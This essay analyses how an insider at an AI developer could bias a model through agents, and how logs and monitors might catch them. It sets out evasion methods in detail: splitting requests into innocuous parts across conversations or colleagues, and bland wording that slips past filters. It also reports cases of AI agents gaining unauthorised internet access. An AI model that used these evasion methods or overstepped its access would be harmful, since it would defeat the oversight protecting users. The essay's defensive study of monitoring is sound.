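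People can also delegate dishonestly without writing an instruction. In a supplementary experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing how each had reported past die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An engineer's choice of agent may therefore also be evidence of intent, which is another reason to log it.

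Delegation can sometimes make people behave better. The title of *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this result for a game in which a group suffers if its members contribute too little.

### From dice to research staff

A developer can't use the experiments to estimate how many of its researchers would tamper with a model. Everyone in the die-roll task saw the same ten rolls, worth 35 cents in total, so the most anyone could gain by lying was 25 cents. Nobody risked prosecution or expected a security team to read what they wrote. The tasks also had no social side, as Köbis and colleagues point out, so they didn't test collusion or loyalty to a boss.

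The difference between delegation methods is more likely to carry over. Köbis and colleagues attribute this difference to the moral discomfort of spelling out a lie. An insider who has already decided to tamper with a model may feel little discomfort, but still has good reason to be vague if someone may read the log.

The tasks also make hinting unusually easy. In the die-roll task, the profitable lie is always to report a higher number. Both the writer and the agent have this information, so the participant who "would not be too sad" to earn more did not need to explain further. But agents behaved inconsistently when the writer wanted only partial cheating, and Köbis and colleagues think this may be because those instructions were ambiguous.

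### The price of vagueness

The engineer's aim is harder to guess than a wish for more money. An agent asked only to improve the leadership answers has no particular reason to favour the chief executive, and will probably write a thousand fairly balanced examples. To get biased examples, the engineer has to convey the aim somehow. It might appear in a context file, an answer to the agent's question, a plan the agent writes for approval, or a correction to the first batch. An engineer who avoids all of these may get balanced examples instead.

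Users have many chances to reveal their aim during a working session. In the test sessions for *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, the user sent about seven messages on average, and 27 in one of the longest. *SWE-chat* separates users' objections into corrections, rejections and reports that something is broken. Corrections are probably the most useful to a reviewer because they add information missing from the original request.

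The engineer's earlier reply was a correction, saying that the examples about the chief executive were good and the rest should be more like them. An honest author might also send it, perhaps because those examples were better written. Suppose, again with an invented number, that after the same bland opening a malicious author is 25 times as likely as an honest one to send this reply. The odds that the author is malicious then rise from 1:5,000 to 1:200. The evidence of malice is still weak, but it might be enough for a reviewer to open the examples.

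Clarifying questions are a less dependable source. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of software-operations task, each in 32 wordings that varied the clarity of the intention, the clarity of the target and the damage a mistake could do. The agents asked more questions as the target became less clear, such as which of several old branches of code to delete. Vague intentions had a less regular effect. Across four levels, from the clearest intention to the vaguest, Anthropic's Claude Code tool, running Haiku 4.5, asked questions in 30%, 34%, 63% and 50% of runs.

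Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can list the possible branches and ask which one the user means, while a vague purpose gives it nothing definite to ask about. If they are right, an agent might ask the engineer where to save the leadership examples but never ask whom the examples should favour.

How often agents ask questions also varies widely between models. DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7% of its runs in those tests. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each of simulated office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In real use, Claude Code stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to an Anthropic study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere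 else*.

Developers may be able to get agents to ask more questions. Codex-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, asked questions in about 32% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex tool but in only 11% inside another program, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model a more explicit way to ask. If so, adding such a feature to research agents could help the log capture more of their users' intentions.

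An agent that doesn't ask has to guess, so the user loses some control. When the agents in Ji and colleagues' study acted, they did exactly what the user intended, and nothing more, in 51% of runs with the clearest intentions and 29% of runs with the vaguest. The tasks were routine and had an honest purpose, which the agent could often work out from its surroundings.

### Whether a capable agent can guess the aim

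An experienced assistant often knows what the boss wants without being told. If a research agent could do the same, an engineer who wanted biased examples might get them with a bland request, and the log would contain no sign of that intent.

Liu and colleagues tested a related ability with 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task had five requirements. The opening instruction covered at most two, and in 39% of tasks it covered none. The agent could discover the rest from the project's code and records or by running experiments. In one example, a user wants the software to retry payments that time out. According to the records, most of these payments actually went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice.

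Eight leading models met all five requirements at the first attempt in far fewer tasks when given the incomplete instruction instead of a full one. The share fell by 53 to 67 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5.6-Sol, it fell from 64% to 11%.

Later progress depended mostly on what the user wrote. After each failed attempt, a simulated user described a problem, such as a customer paying twice. The models fixed 37% to 59% of these reported problems on the next attempt, but they met no more than 18% of the remaining unstated requirements before the user complained about them. An insider who had to correct an agent in this way would leave a written record of complaints that its examples were too balanced.

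Incomplete instructions lowered the models' scores more on research tasks than on software tasks. The models earned 30% to 66% of their full-information score on research and 56% to 81% on software. Liu and colleagues explain that an agent often discovers a missing software requirement when it runs the code and something fails. A missing research requirement, such as the right control group, causes no error message, so the agent has to find it in the records.

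These results understate the engineer's difficulty in one respect. The missing requirements in Liu and colleagues' tasks could be found in the project, whereas a secret wish to favour the chief executive could not, unless somebody had written it there. However, a task counted as a success only if the agent met every requirement, and an insider may settle for less, such as a model that favours the chief executive in half of its answers. On the measure that gives partial credit, the best model met 69% of requirements at its first attempt.

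Agents probably guess common wishes more easily than unusual ones. *ACCORD* (2026), a paper on how agents use information from their surroundings, describes them as filling gaps with assumptions that probably come from similar instructions in training. A wish to please the boss may be common enough for an agent to guess, but a backdoor that responds only to a particular phrase requires someone to choose the phrase. For now, vague instructions probably hinder an insider more when the tampering has to be precise, and a crude bias may need little more than a hint.

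In one experiment in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), a model receives a description of a task, the plan a person has given a robot, and answers to some questions, and must name the goals the person left out. An agent that was good at this would let the engineer write less. A reviewer could also use such a model to suggest what the engineer wanted, although its suggestions would be no better than the evidence in the log.

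### Who can tell that a request is odd

The raters in the die-roll study needed little background because they could compare each instruction with the honest answer, which was the number on the die. A reviewer from the security department has no such answer to compare with a request to improve answers about company leadership. The reviewer would see it as a sensible task for an AI developer, and would need to know more about the project to notice anything odd.

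A teammate might know that users had never complained about those answers, or that the team finished work on them a month ago. Such knowledge can make the same request much stronger evidence of malice. In the invented table, 30% of honest authors' instructions about the leadership answers took the bland form. Suppose that figure drops to 0.6% once the work is finished, while the figure for malicious authors stays at 60%. The likelihood ratio is then 100 instead of 2, and the odds that the author is malicious are 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 5,000.

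A developer can give an outside reviewer some of this context by attaching the project plan, recent evaluation results and a list of authorised red-teamers to the log. But in Liu and colleagues' sample of real sessions, 48% of the useful requirements that users added later could not have been inferred from the project, so a reviewer with full access to the project may still find many honest requests puzzling. The developer could also require a short statement of purpose, but it would come from the same engineer whose instruction is under review.

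Close colleagues usually have the most context, but they may like the engineer, report to them, or share the engineer's view that the chief executive deserves better treatment. A teammate who helped with the leadership examples may be reluctant to call them suspicious. A reviewer from a neighbouring project might be a reasonable compromise, with enough technical knowledge to ask good questions and less reason to overlook a bad answer.

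Where agents have replaced an engineer's teammates, the engineer may be the only person who knows what the project needs. A reviewer who wanted the background would then have to get it from the engineer or from documents the engineer's agents wrote.

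## Requests split into innocuous parts

So far the engineer has put the whole plan into one request and a few corrections. The engineer could instead divide it among several requests that a colleague might make in any ordinary week:

- To a data agent: draft sample answers to leadership questions from the chief executive's point of view.
- To another data agent: draft answers to the same questions from the points of view of the heads of finance and research.
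- To an agent that prepares training runs: cut the combined file by half so that the run finishes on Friday.
- To a testing agent: replace the old leadership questions in the evaluation with newer ones.

None of these requests is an instruction to favour anybody. But if the cut removes mostly the other executives' answers, and the new test happens to leave out questions on which the executives disagree, the released model may still favour the chief executive.

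### Why single entries can reveal nothing

Splitting means dividing a harmful request into parts that each look innocuous. Researchers call it a decomposition attack. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define it with a harmful aim *h* and a series of sub-requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ:

*q*₁, …, *q*ₖ together achieve *h*, but no single *q*ᵢ achieves *h*

A part can satisfy this definition and still look odd, so they also describe what the attacker hopes a reader will infer:

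P(*h* | latest message) ≈ 0, but P(*h* | all messages so far) → 1

When an attacker splits a request into parts that each look innocuous, a reviewer who reads entries one at a time will miss the plan, however carefully they read. Suppose each of the engineer's four requests makes up 1% of what honest staff write and 1% of what malicious insiders write. The likelihood ratio for each entry is then 1, so reading it doesn't change the odds that its author is malicious. Now suppose that one honest author in 1,000 makes all four requests about the same file in a given month, compared with half of the insiders who have such a plan. The likelihood ratio for the combination is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500, which would raise the odds that an author is malicious from 1 to 10,000 to 1 to 20. These numbers are invented, but they show that the combination can be strong evidence even when each request alone is no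 evidence at all.

The parts of a split request can look innocent. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark of split requests to agents, used 253 harmful tasks. The researchers showed each part on its own to three guard models, which are classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Each guard model labelled about 97% of the parts benign. If a task had seven parts, each with an independent 3% chance of being flagged, a guard model would flag at least one part in only 19% of tasks. Some of those flags would be luck, since guard models also flag honest text.

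### Reading the conversation so far

The obvious remedy is to read the requests together. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors*, which Pramod and colleagues describe. Chen and colleagues took harmful agent tasks from an existing collection, rewrote each as a series of seemingly benign sub-tasks, and had people check the results. They also marked the sub-task at which the harmful goal became achievable.

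After each prompt, their reviewing model read all the user's prompts so far, estimated the probability of harmful intent, and halted the conversation if the estimate crossed a threshold. This worked better than judging each prompt alone. They tried ten reviewing models, and a small model with a carefully designed prompt beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. Mixing in unrelated benign tasks made the harm harder to recognise. Their scoring was generous in one respect, because a flag on the first sub-task earned full credit even if nothing suspicious had happened yet.

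Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark on 582 harmful and 583 benign task sequences from Chen and colleagues' collection. The harmful sequences had three to thirteen sub-requests, with a median of seven. The original sequences contained only the user's messages, so they had a Gemma 4 model write the agent's replies and invent the results of its tool calls, which brought the average to about 30 messages per sequence. They then had the same model act as the reviewer and rate suspicion from 1 to 10, in 14 configurations that differed in what it read and what it had to judge.

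They report AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful sequence scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. If three harmful sequences score 9, 7 and 4, and three innocent ones score 6, 2 and 1, the harmful sequence scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

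| What the reviewing model read and judged | AUC | Recall at a 10% false-positive rate | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole history, for what the tasks jointly achieve | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole history, for how harmful the agent's current action is | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that a separate step picked from the history | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

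Reading the whole history cut the share of missed sequences from 22% to 4%, but the false-positive rate would create a lot of work at a large developer. The direction of the result is fairly reliable, since the AUC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher with the whole history than with the current message alone on all nine models that ran both configurations.

A reviewer reading one message at a time caught 78% of split requests, probably because many of the parts were not innocuous. In one sequence, before the request that completes the plan, the agent emails a company's staff to trick them into revealing their passwords, then logs in with the passwords it collects. A reviewer could object to those steps without seeing the history. The agent's replies also describe what it is about to do, whereas the engineer's log entries might contain only the requests. The engineer's four requests include no step like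 stealing passwords, so the 78% is probably weak evidence of how often a reviewer would catch them, and the 96% may be too optimistic as well.

When Pramod and colleagues inserted an unrelated benign request into each gap between harmful sub-requests with a probability of one half, recall fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the configuration. But an engineer's ordinary work would put dozens or hundreds of benign requests into each gap.

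Two features of the benchmark also limit what a developer can learn from it. The same Gemma model wrote every agent reply and tool result, with access to the harmful goal. When Pramod and colleagues hid the goal and regenerated 50 harmful sequences, the whole-history reviewer caught 40 of them instead of 42, so this leak does not seem to explain the scores. The second limit is more serious for insider risk. Pramod and colleagues caution that good performance on their benchmark "does not say anything about the robustness to an intentional adversary", such as an insider who knows that someone reads the log.

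### What the extra reading costs

A reviewing model that rereads the whole history after every message has to read much more text as the history grows. With 30 messages of equal length, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages' worth of text, instead of the 30 it would read if it read each message once. With 1,000 messages, it reads 500,500 instead of 1,000. A developer could do this for a single conversation, but probably not for everything an engineer types in a year.

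Asking the model to reason step by step before each score also takes much more computation, and it may not help. With four of Chen and colleagues' prompts, Gemma 4 wrote roughly 50 to 80 times as much text, and its AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.04. Qwen3.6, another openly available model, wrote 38 to 113 times as much and did slightly worse. Adding worked examples to the prompt led Gemma 4 to give the top score to so many innocent sequences that no threshold could keep false positives within 10%.

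### When a flag comes early enough

The last column of the table concerns the timing of flags. A flag on the first message may be little more than a guess, and a flag raised after the data has left the organization comes too late. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when it makes the tool call that carries out the overall goal.

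In the password example, which has 72 messages numbered from 0, the agent drafts the deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from 25 to 68, so a first flag at 14 counts as early and one at 71 counts as late. This window is unusually long compared with the median of 10 messages.

The best configuration placed its first flag inside the window in only half of the harmful sequences. That figure somewhat overstates its performance, because Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best result on the test data. When they fixed the threshold in advance, the figure fell to 38%.

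Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, and many of those were reasonable. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting the deceptive email, two fell on steps that were already harmful, and one was unrelated to anything harmful. An early flag that automatically blocks the agent may interrupt honest work, but a flag on preparation is useful if it only prompts a person to take a look.

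The engineer's case is also less urgent than data theft, which can happen within seconds. Biased examples don't harm users until the developer releases a model trained on them, perhaps weeks later, so a reviewer who reads the engineer's requests together once a week may still be in time to prevent harm. Weekly review would also require much less reading. If the engineer writes 1,000 messages spread evenly over four weeks and the reviewer rereads everything so far at the end of each week, the reviewer reads 250 + 500 + 750 + 1,000 = 2,500 messages in total, compared with 500,500 if they reread everything after each message.

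### Parts spread across the log

The reviewers in Chen et al. and Pramod et al. had a considerable advantage because they saw all the parts in order, in one conversation. An insider can send requests a month apart, use a different agent for each, start some from a shared account, and ask a colleague to handle the test. Each conversation then contains only one part, so a reviewer who reads every conversation in full is no better off than one who reads single messages.

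The difficulty then is knowing which entries belong together. Trying every combination is impractical, because if staff write 100,000 instructions in a month, there are about 4 quintillion possible sets of four.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by splitting an attack across conversations. They gave a supervising model a set of difficult hacking exercises. It passed narrow pieces to more capable agents, each in a fresh conversation, and described each piece as ordinary engineering. A reviewing model that read one conversation at a time almost always caught the attack when all its parts were in the same conversation, but caught the split version only 20% of the time.

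The supervising model was gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. On its own, it solved none of the exercises. When more capable agents did the pieces, it solved 37% to 40%. An insider could run a model like this at home to divide up the work, and the company's log would contain only the pieces, not the plan. Pramod and colleagues point out that if the supervising agent runs inside the company, its own record is the best place to look because it contains every sub-request the agent sent.

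Outsiders have already split work into innocuous parts. Brown and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers used its Claude Code tool against about thirty targets and presented the work as small defensive tasks. Anthropic later identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

### Grouping by person

The simplest way to reassemble a split request is to collect everything one person has asked for. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated users who each sent between 10 and 400 prompts. The harmful users tried to get answers to dangerous biology and cybersecurity questions by asking about smaller parts of them.

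Judging each prompt separately worked poorly. An off-the-shelf guard model had an AUC of 0.60, only a little better than guessing. After training on a sample of the attack's prompts, it reached 0.76. Dividing a question into more parts made each prompt look more benign.

Brown and colleagues then tried giving a model up to 100 of each user's most recent prompts. An attacker could defeat this by sending enough harmless prompts to push the harmful ones out of that set. Their better method kept the 30 prompts with the highest individual suspicion scores, however old, and asked a model to judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller guard model, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Harmless prompts still raised the false-positive rate for every classifier they tried.

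Keeping the most suspicious prompts helps only if the parts look slightly suspicious. Suppose the engineer writes 600 instructions in a month, and the four that make up the split request look no odder than the rest. The chance that all four are among the 30 the system keeps is about 1 in 195,000. A developer would do better to have a model read all 600 together, which the weekly schedule might make practical.

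The method also requires the developer to trace every prompt to the right user, which is easier with staff who sign in with security keys than with customers who can open new accounts. The method still fails when the engineer asks a colleague to cut the file in half, because the colleague's record contains one sensible request and the engineer's record lacks the step that created the bias.

### Grouping by topic, project or artefact

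A reviewer could instead group entries by subject, regardless of who wrote them. Brown and colleagues (2026) automated this. Their software converts the text of each session into a list of numbers, so that sessions with similar content have similar numbers, and adds each new session to the closest existing group. When several sessions in a group have moderately high suspicion scores, a second model reads them together, even if they come from different accounts.

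This system caught the spread-out attacks about 30% earlier than a reviewer that judged sessions separately, and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. Its advantage shrank as honest traffic grew. Honest conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 or 100 to 1 in the tests, and the ratio would be far higher at a developer with one tamperer among its staff. The method also depends on the parts resembling each other. The two requests for sample answers would probably land in the same group, but a request to cut a file in half might join hundreds of other requests about file sizes.

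A developer has information that a company serving anonymous customers lacks, such as which project a session belongs to and which files it changed. Neither study by Brown and colleagues tested grouping by project or artefact, so the case for either grouping rests on how the work is organised.

| Entries grouped by | What comes together | How a part can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Person | One author's requests across weeks, agents and projects | A colleague or a shared account makes the request |
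| Project | Different people's requests for the same piece of work | The author files it under another project |
| Artefact | Every session that changed the same dataset, test or model | It leaves no recorded link to the artefact |

Grouping log entries by project matches how staff think about their work, and a reviewer can read the entries beside the project plan. But the insider often chooses the project label, and the data, training and evaluation teams may each have their own project for the same model. A large project could also contain thousands of honest requests.

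An artefact is harder to relabel. If files carry session numbers, a reviewer can start from the leadership examples and retrieve the sessions in which they were written, shortened or approved. That might be six sessions over five weeks, including the colleague's. The reviewer would see that one person requested balanced material and another then removed half of it, which is a good reason to check what was removed.

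The choice of starting artefact matters a great deal. Starting from the finished model would bring in nearly every session that contributed to its training, which is almost the whole log. Starting from the leadership file would leave out the change to the test, because the test is a separate file that never becomes part of the training data. To include that change, the developer would have to record which tests it used on which model and group each dataset with the tests for the same topic. Even then, some useful parts of a split request leave no file behind, such as asking an agent to explain how the company checks new data.

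For goal tampering, grouping requests by the artefact they affect is probably the best way to start, because the plan can only work if something changes the model or the tests that people rely on. If a group looks odd, the reviewer can read each contributor's other requests from the same period. But the reviewer still has to recognise an odd group, and a longer history does not guarantee that. In tests where an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes, showing the monitor more history was not enough, but tracking how suspicion built up from one change to the next helped.

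### A theoretical limit on judging parts

Better reviewing models might seem likely to solve the problem eventually, even if they read each entry alone. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter of this kind can succeed in general. They consider a filter that checks every text passing in or out of a model against a set *P* of permissible texts. A forbidden text *w* may consist of permissible pieces that a user knows how to put together:

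*w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where every piece *e*ᵢ is in *P*

Here *S* is the knowledge of how the pieces fit together. The user requests each piece in a separate conversation and assembles them elsewhere. The filter can assess every piece correctly and still fail, because it never has access to the other pieces or to *S*.

Even if a filter allows a model only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", a user could treat them as 1 and 0 and ask for a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, "Always favour the chief executive" (33 characters with spaces) would take 264 answers. This assumes that the model can follow such instructions accurately and that nobody blocks the strange questions. A developer could prevent this by permitting only a short list of pre-approved exchanges, but a research agent so limited would be of little use.

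The argument shows that an attacker can always split a request in principle, but not that doing so is easy. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to know the structure and which pieces to request. That may be a serious obstacle for someone who wants a model to supply expertise they lack, but it is less of an obstacle for an engineer whose job is building training datasets.

They also did not study "global" censorship methods, which consider inputs and outputs together. They expect these methods to remain vulnerable to assembled requests, though one of their stricter impossibility results would no longer apply. A reviewer inside a developer may have a further advantage over the filter they describe. An outside attacker can assemble the pieces on a private computer, but an insider who wants to tamper with the company's model has to bring the assembled dataset back into the company's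 training pipeline. The reviewer can then open the dataset and count how many answers favour each side, even if they recognised none of the requests that produced it.

A request can still be hard to judge when a reviewer sees all its parts together. Glukhov and colleagues also draw on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no general procedure can determine from a program's code how every possible program will behave. They note that the theorem strictly concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and it does not stop anyone from correctly judging a particular program. For training data, the practical obstacle is that poisoned examples can get past even a well-informed filter, as noted earlier. A count should reveal a crude tilt towards one executive, but it might not reveal a backdoor built from ordinary-looking examples.

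The assembled file also doesn't show whether the engineer meant to skew the data. If 450 of the 500 remaining answers take the chief executive's point of view, the reviewer can see that the data is lopsided and keep it out of the training run. But the engineer can still say that the agent cut the file carelessly to meet Friday's deadline, and all four requests are consistent with that explanation.

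## How much there is to review

A reviewer comparing the engineer's four requests with the finished leadership file might need an hour to see that something is wrong. A large developer's log would contain thousands of similar groups of requests, nearly all of them honest, and nobody would know in advance which ones to examine closely. The log's value therefore depends partly on how many reviewers the developer can afford and how carefully they still read after months of finding nothing wrong.

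### Instructions and agent actions

In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, Mint reports. An automated monitor checks each action before it takes effect. It analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated checks, and about 50 a week reach a person.

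The second system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If both outlets describe the same flags, the system processes 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and a person sees one in every one to two million.

Most of those transcripts can't begin with something a person typed. Even if 10,000 people used the platform, each would have to start at least 5,000 transcripts a week to account for them all. Other agents and automated jobs presumably start most of them.

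There seems to be no public figure for how many instructions a developer's staff write, so the following is a rough estimate. An Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions found that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If a developer has 4,000 staff who do the same, and each sends a message every ten minutes of use, they would write 480,000 instructions a week, or about 100,000 per working day. The headcount and the message rate are guesses, and the total could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

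The estimate suggests that reading instructions is a much smaller job than reading everything agents do. Anthropic's billion decisions in August average about 226 million a week, which would be about 470 for each of the 480,000 instructions.

There are still far too many instructions for people to read in full. Reviewing 100,000 instructions at five minutes each would take 8,333 hours, or one day's work for more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. The people best able to judge the instructions also have other material to review. Inside Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

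### Why nearly all flags are false

A developer can use a keyword filter or a reviewing model, which are cheaper than an expert, to pick out the instructions that people should read. Security teams have long done the same with records of computer activity. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains why the results are often disappointing.

Axelsson imagined an office with a couple of dozen users whose computers produce a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so 20 of the million records contain evidence of an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, which still sounds accurate, only 2% are real, because there are so many more harmless records. The base-rate fallacy is overlooking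 this and assuming that an alarm from an accurate detector is probably real.

With *b* for the base rate, *R* for recall and *F* for the false-positive rate, the formula is:

share of flags that are true = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

Suppose a developer's staff write 100,000 instructions a day and one in a million is malicious, which is one every ten days. A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would produce an average of 0.09 true flags and 1,000 false ones a day, so about one flag in 11,000 would be true. At five minutes per flag, review would take 83 hours a day, enough to occupy about ten people. The table shows how the work changes with the false-positive rate.

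| False-positive rate | False flags a day | Reading time a day | True flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 833 hours | 1 in 111,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 83 hours | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8 hours | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 5 minutes | 1 in 12 |

The top row uses the false-positive rate at which the best reviewers of split requests caught 96% of harmful sequences. For half of its flags to be correct, the filter would have to flag fewer than one in a million honest instructions.

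Improving recall barely changes these proportions. If the filter in the second row caught every malicious instruction, one flag in 10,000 would be true instead of one in 11,000. In Axelsson's example, the false-alarm rate also mattered much more than the detection rate.

Nobody knows whether one in a million is realistic for insiders, but there is at least one published count for misbehaviour by agents. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to the internet during security tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is one known incident per 120 million transcripts. A filter with a 1% false-positive rate would have produced about 4.8 million false flags on the same transcripts. One of the four incidents happened in January, and nobody found it until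 August.

Searching old records can also be expensive. OpenAI is searching its data to find out the extent of its agents' unauthorised access to outside websites, and the search reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day, according to The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*.

A developer can let flags accumulate before acting on them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and it analyses policies that wait before responding. A developer could apply this idea by counting flags per person. In the example each employee writes 25 instructions a day, so with a 1% false-positive rate an honest employee collects about five flags in a month of 20 working days. An insider who sent 20 malicious instructions in that month would collect about 18 more and stand out. False positives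 are unlikely to be spread so evenly, though. Red-teamers would have high counts every month, and an insider who used bland wording might have no more flags than anyone else.

Another option is to filter the flags again. Anthropic's later checks reduce 100,000 flags a week to about 50, or one in 2,000. Fifty flags are easy to read, but each stage can discard true ones. If the first stage has 90% recall and the later stages keep half of the true flags, overall recall is 45%. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts written to resemble harmful behaviour), but according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, it does not publish how many of them get through the later filters to a person. Outsiders therefore can't work out the overall recall, even for the agent misbehaviour the system was built to find.

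### Reading a random sample

Any filter relies on someone's idea of what malicious instructions look like, and an insider who guesses that idea can word instructions so that the filter misses them. A random sample avoids this problem because the person who writes an instruction can't influence whether the developer selects it for review.

Suppose an insider sends *k* malicious instructions. The developer reads a share *s* of all instructions, and a reviewer who reads a malicious one recognises it with probability *r*. Reviewers catch any given malicious instruction with probability *sr* and miss it with probability 1 − *sr*. If the outcomes are independent, they miss all *k* with probability (1 − *sr*)ᵏ, so:

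P(catching at least one) = 1 − (1 − *sr*)ᵏ

For 20 malicious instructions and a recognition rate of one half, the same invented developer gets these results:

| Share read | Instructions read a day | Reading time a day | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 83 hours | 10% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 833 hours | 64% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 4,167 hours | 99.7% |

Reading a random 1% sample of instructions takes as long as reading the filter's 1,000 daily flags. If the filter recognises an insider's instructions 90% of the time, reading the flags is a much better use of that time. But if the insider writes exactly as honest colleagues do, the filter flags the insider's instructions at the same 1% rate as everyone else's, and reading the flags is no better than reading a random sample.

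The independence assumption is the weak point of the formula. A developer can make the draws independent by choosing instructions at random, but the chances of recognition are linked because one person wrote all 20 instructions, and a careful insider can make them all equally hard to recognise. Suppose half of all insiders write so openly that a reviewer always recognises their instructions, and half write so blandly that a reviewer never does. The average recognition rate is still one half, but the chance of catching an insider with a 50% sample is about 50% instead of 99.7%, and reading the entire log would not raise it.

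Sampling single instructions also works badly when someone splits a plan across several requests. If a reviewer has to see all four of the engineer's requests to notice the plan, a 10% sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing them all, and even a 50% sample has only a 1 in 16 chance. A developer can avoid this by sampling whole groups, such as every session that changed a particular dataset. Sampling 10% of groups gives the reviewer a 10% chance of seeing the four requests together, as long as the log connects them.

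Finding no malicious instructions in a sample only puts an upper limit on how common they are. If reviewers read *n* randomly chosen instructions, would have recognised any malicious one, and find none, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean instructions, the rate could still be as high as three in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million clean instructions, or about 12 years of reading 1,000 per working day. The same limitation applies to the clean results of Anthropic's discontinued checks on post-training data, and the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* doesn't give the sample size needed to calculate the upper limit.

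Random reading may do more good by deterring violations than by detecting them. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* reports on an October 2026 working paper in which Joshua Gans and Richard Holden modelled an AI agent that can break a rule and try to hide it. In their model, infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent does not know before acting whether an audit will follow, and the penalty is large enough.

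This theory is about software, but its conditions are also useful for thinking about staff. A developer can meet the second condition by drawing the sample only after the instructions are in the log. A tamper-evident log partly meets the first, since the engineer can't erase a message, but it doesn't help if the message looked harmless when it was written. The penalty may be the hardest part. If an insider simply weighs gains against losses and has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must be about ten times the gain to deter them. A junior engineer with a grudge may have little to gain and a career to lose, but an executive who hopes to control a very powerful model might gain more than any employer or court could take away.

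Gans and Holden also find that more frequent audits lead the remaining violators to hide their actions more thoroughly. If reviewers found fewer suspicious instructions after a developer increased its sampling, tampering might have become rarer, or insiders might have become better at hiding it.

### Starting with what an instruction can change

Most instructions at an AI developer can't change a model's goals, so the developer can greatly reduce the reading by focusing on instructions that involve training data, reward functions, evaluations or release decisions.

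Suppose these make up 2% of the 100,000 daily instructions and include 90% of the malicious ones. The base rate among them is then 45 in a million instead of one in a million. If the developer applies the filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate to these 2,000 instructions alone, it produces 20 false flags a day, which take less than two hours to read, and about one flag in 250 is true. But overall recall falls from 90% to 81%. The developer could also skip the filter and read half of the 2,000 at random, which would take 83 hours a day, the same as reading a 1% sample of the whole log.

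The choice of which instructions to review should probably depend on the agent's access rather than the wording of the request. An engineer can describe a cut to the leadership file as tidying up storage, but the agent needs write access to the file to make the cut, and the log records that access.

How much this saves depends on the 2%, an invented figure that may be too low because training models is an AI developer's main business. If 30% of instructions went to agents with access to training data or tests, the filter would still produce 300 false flags a day, and the base rate among those instructions would be only three times the average.

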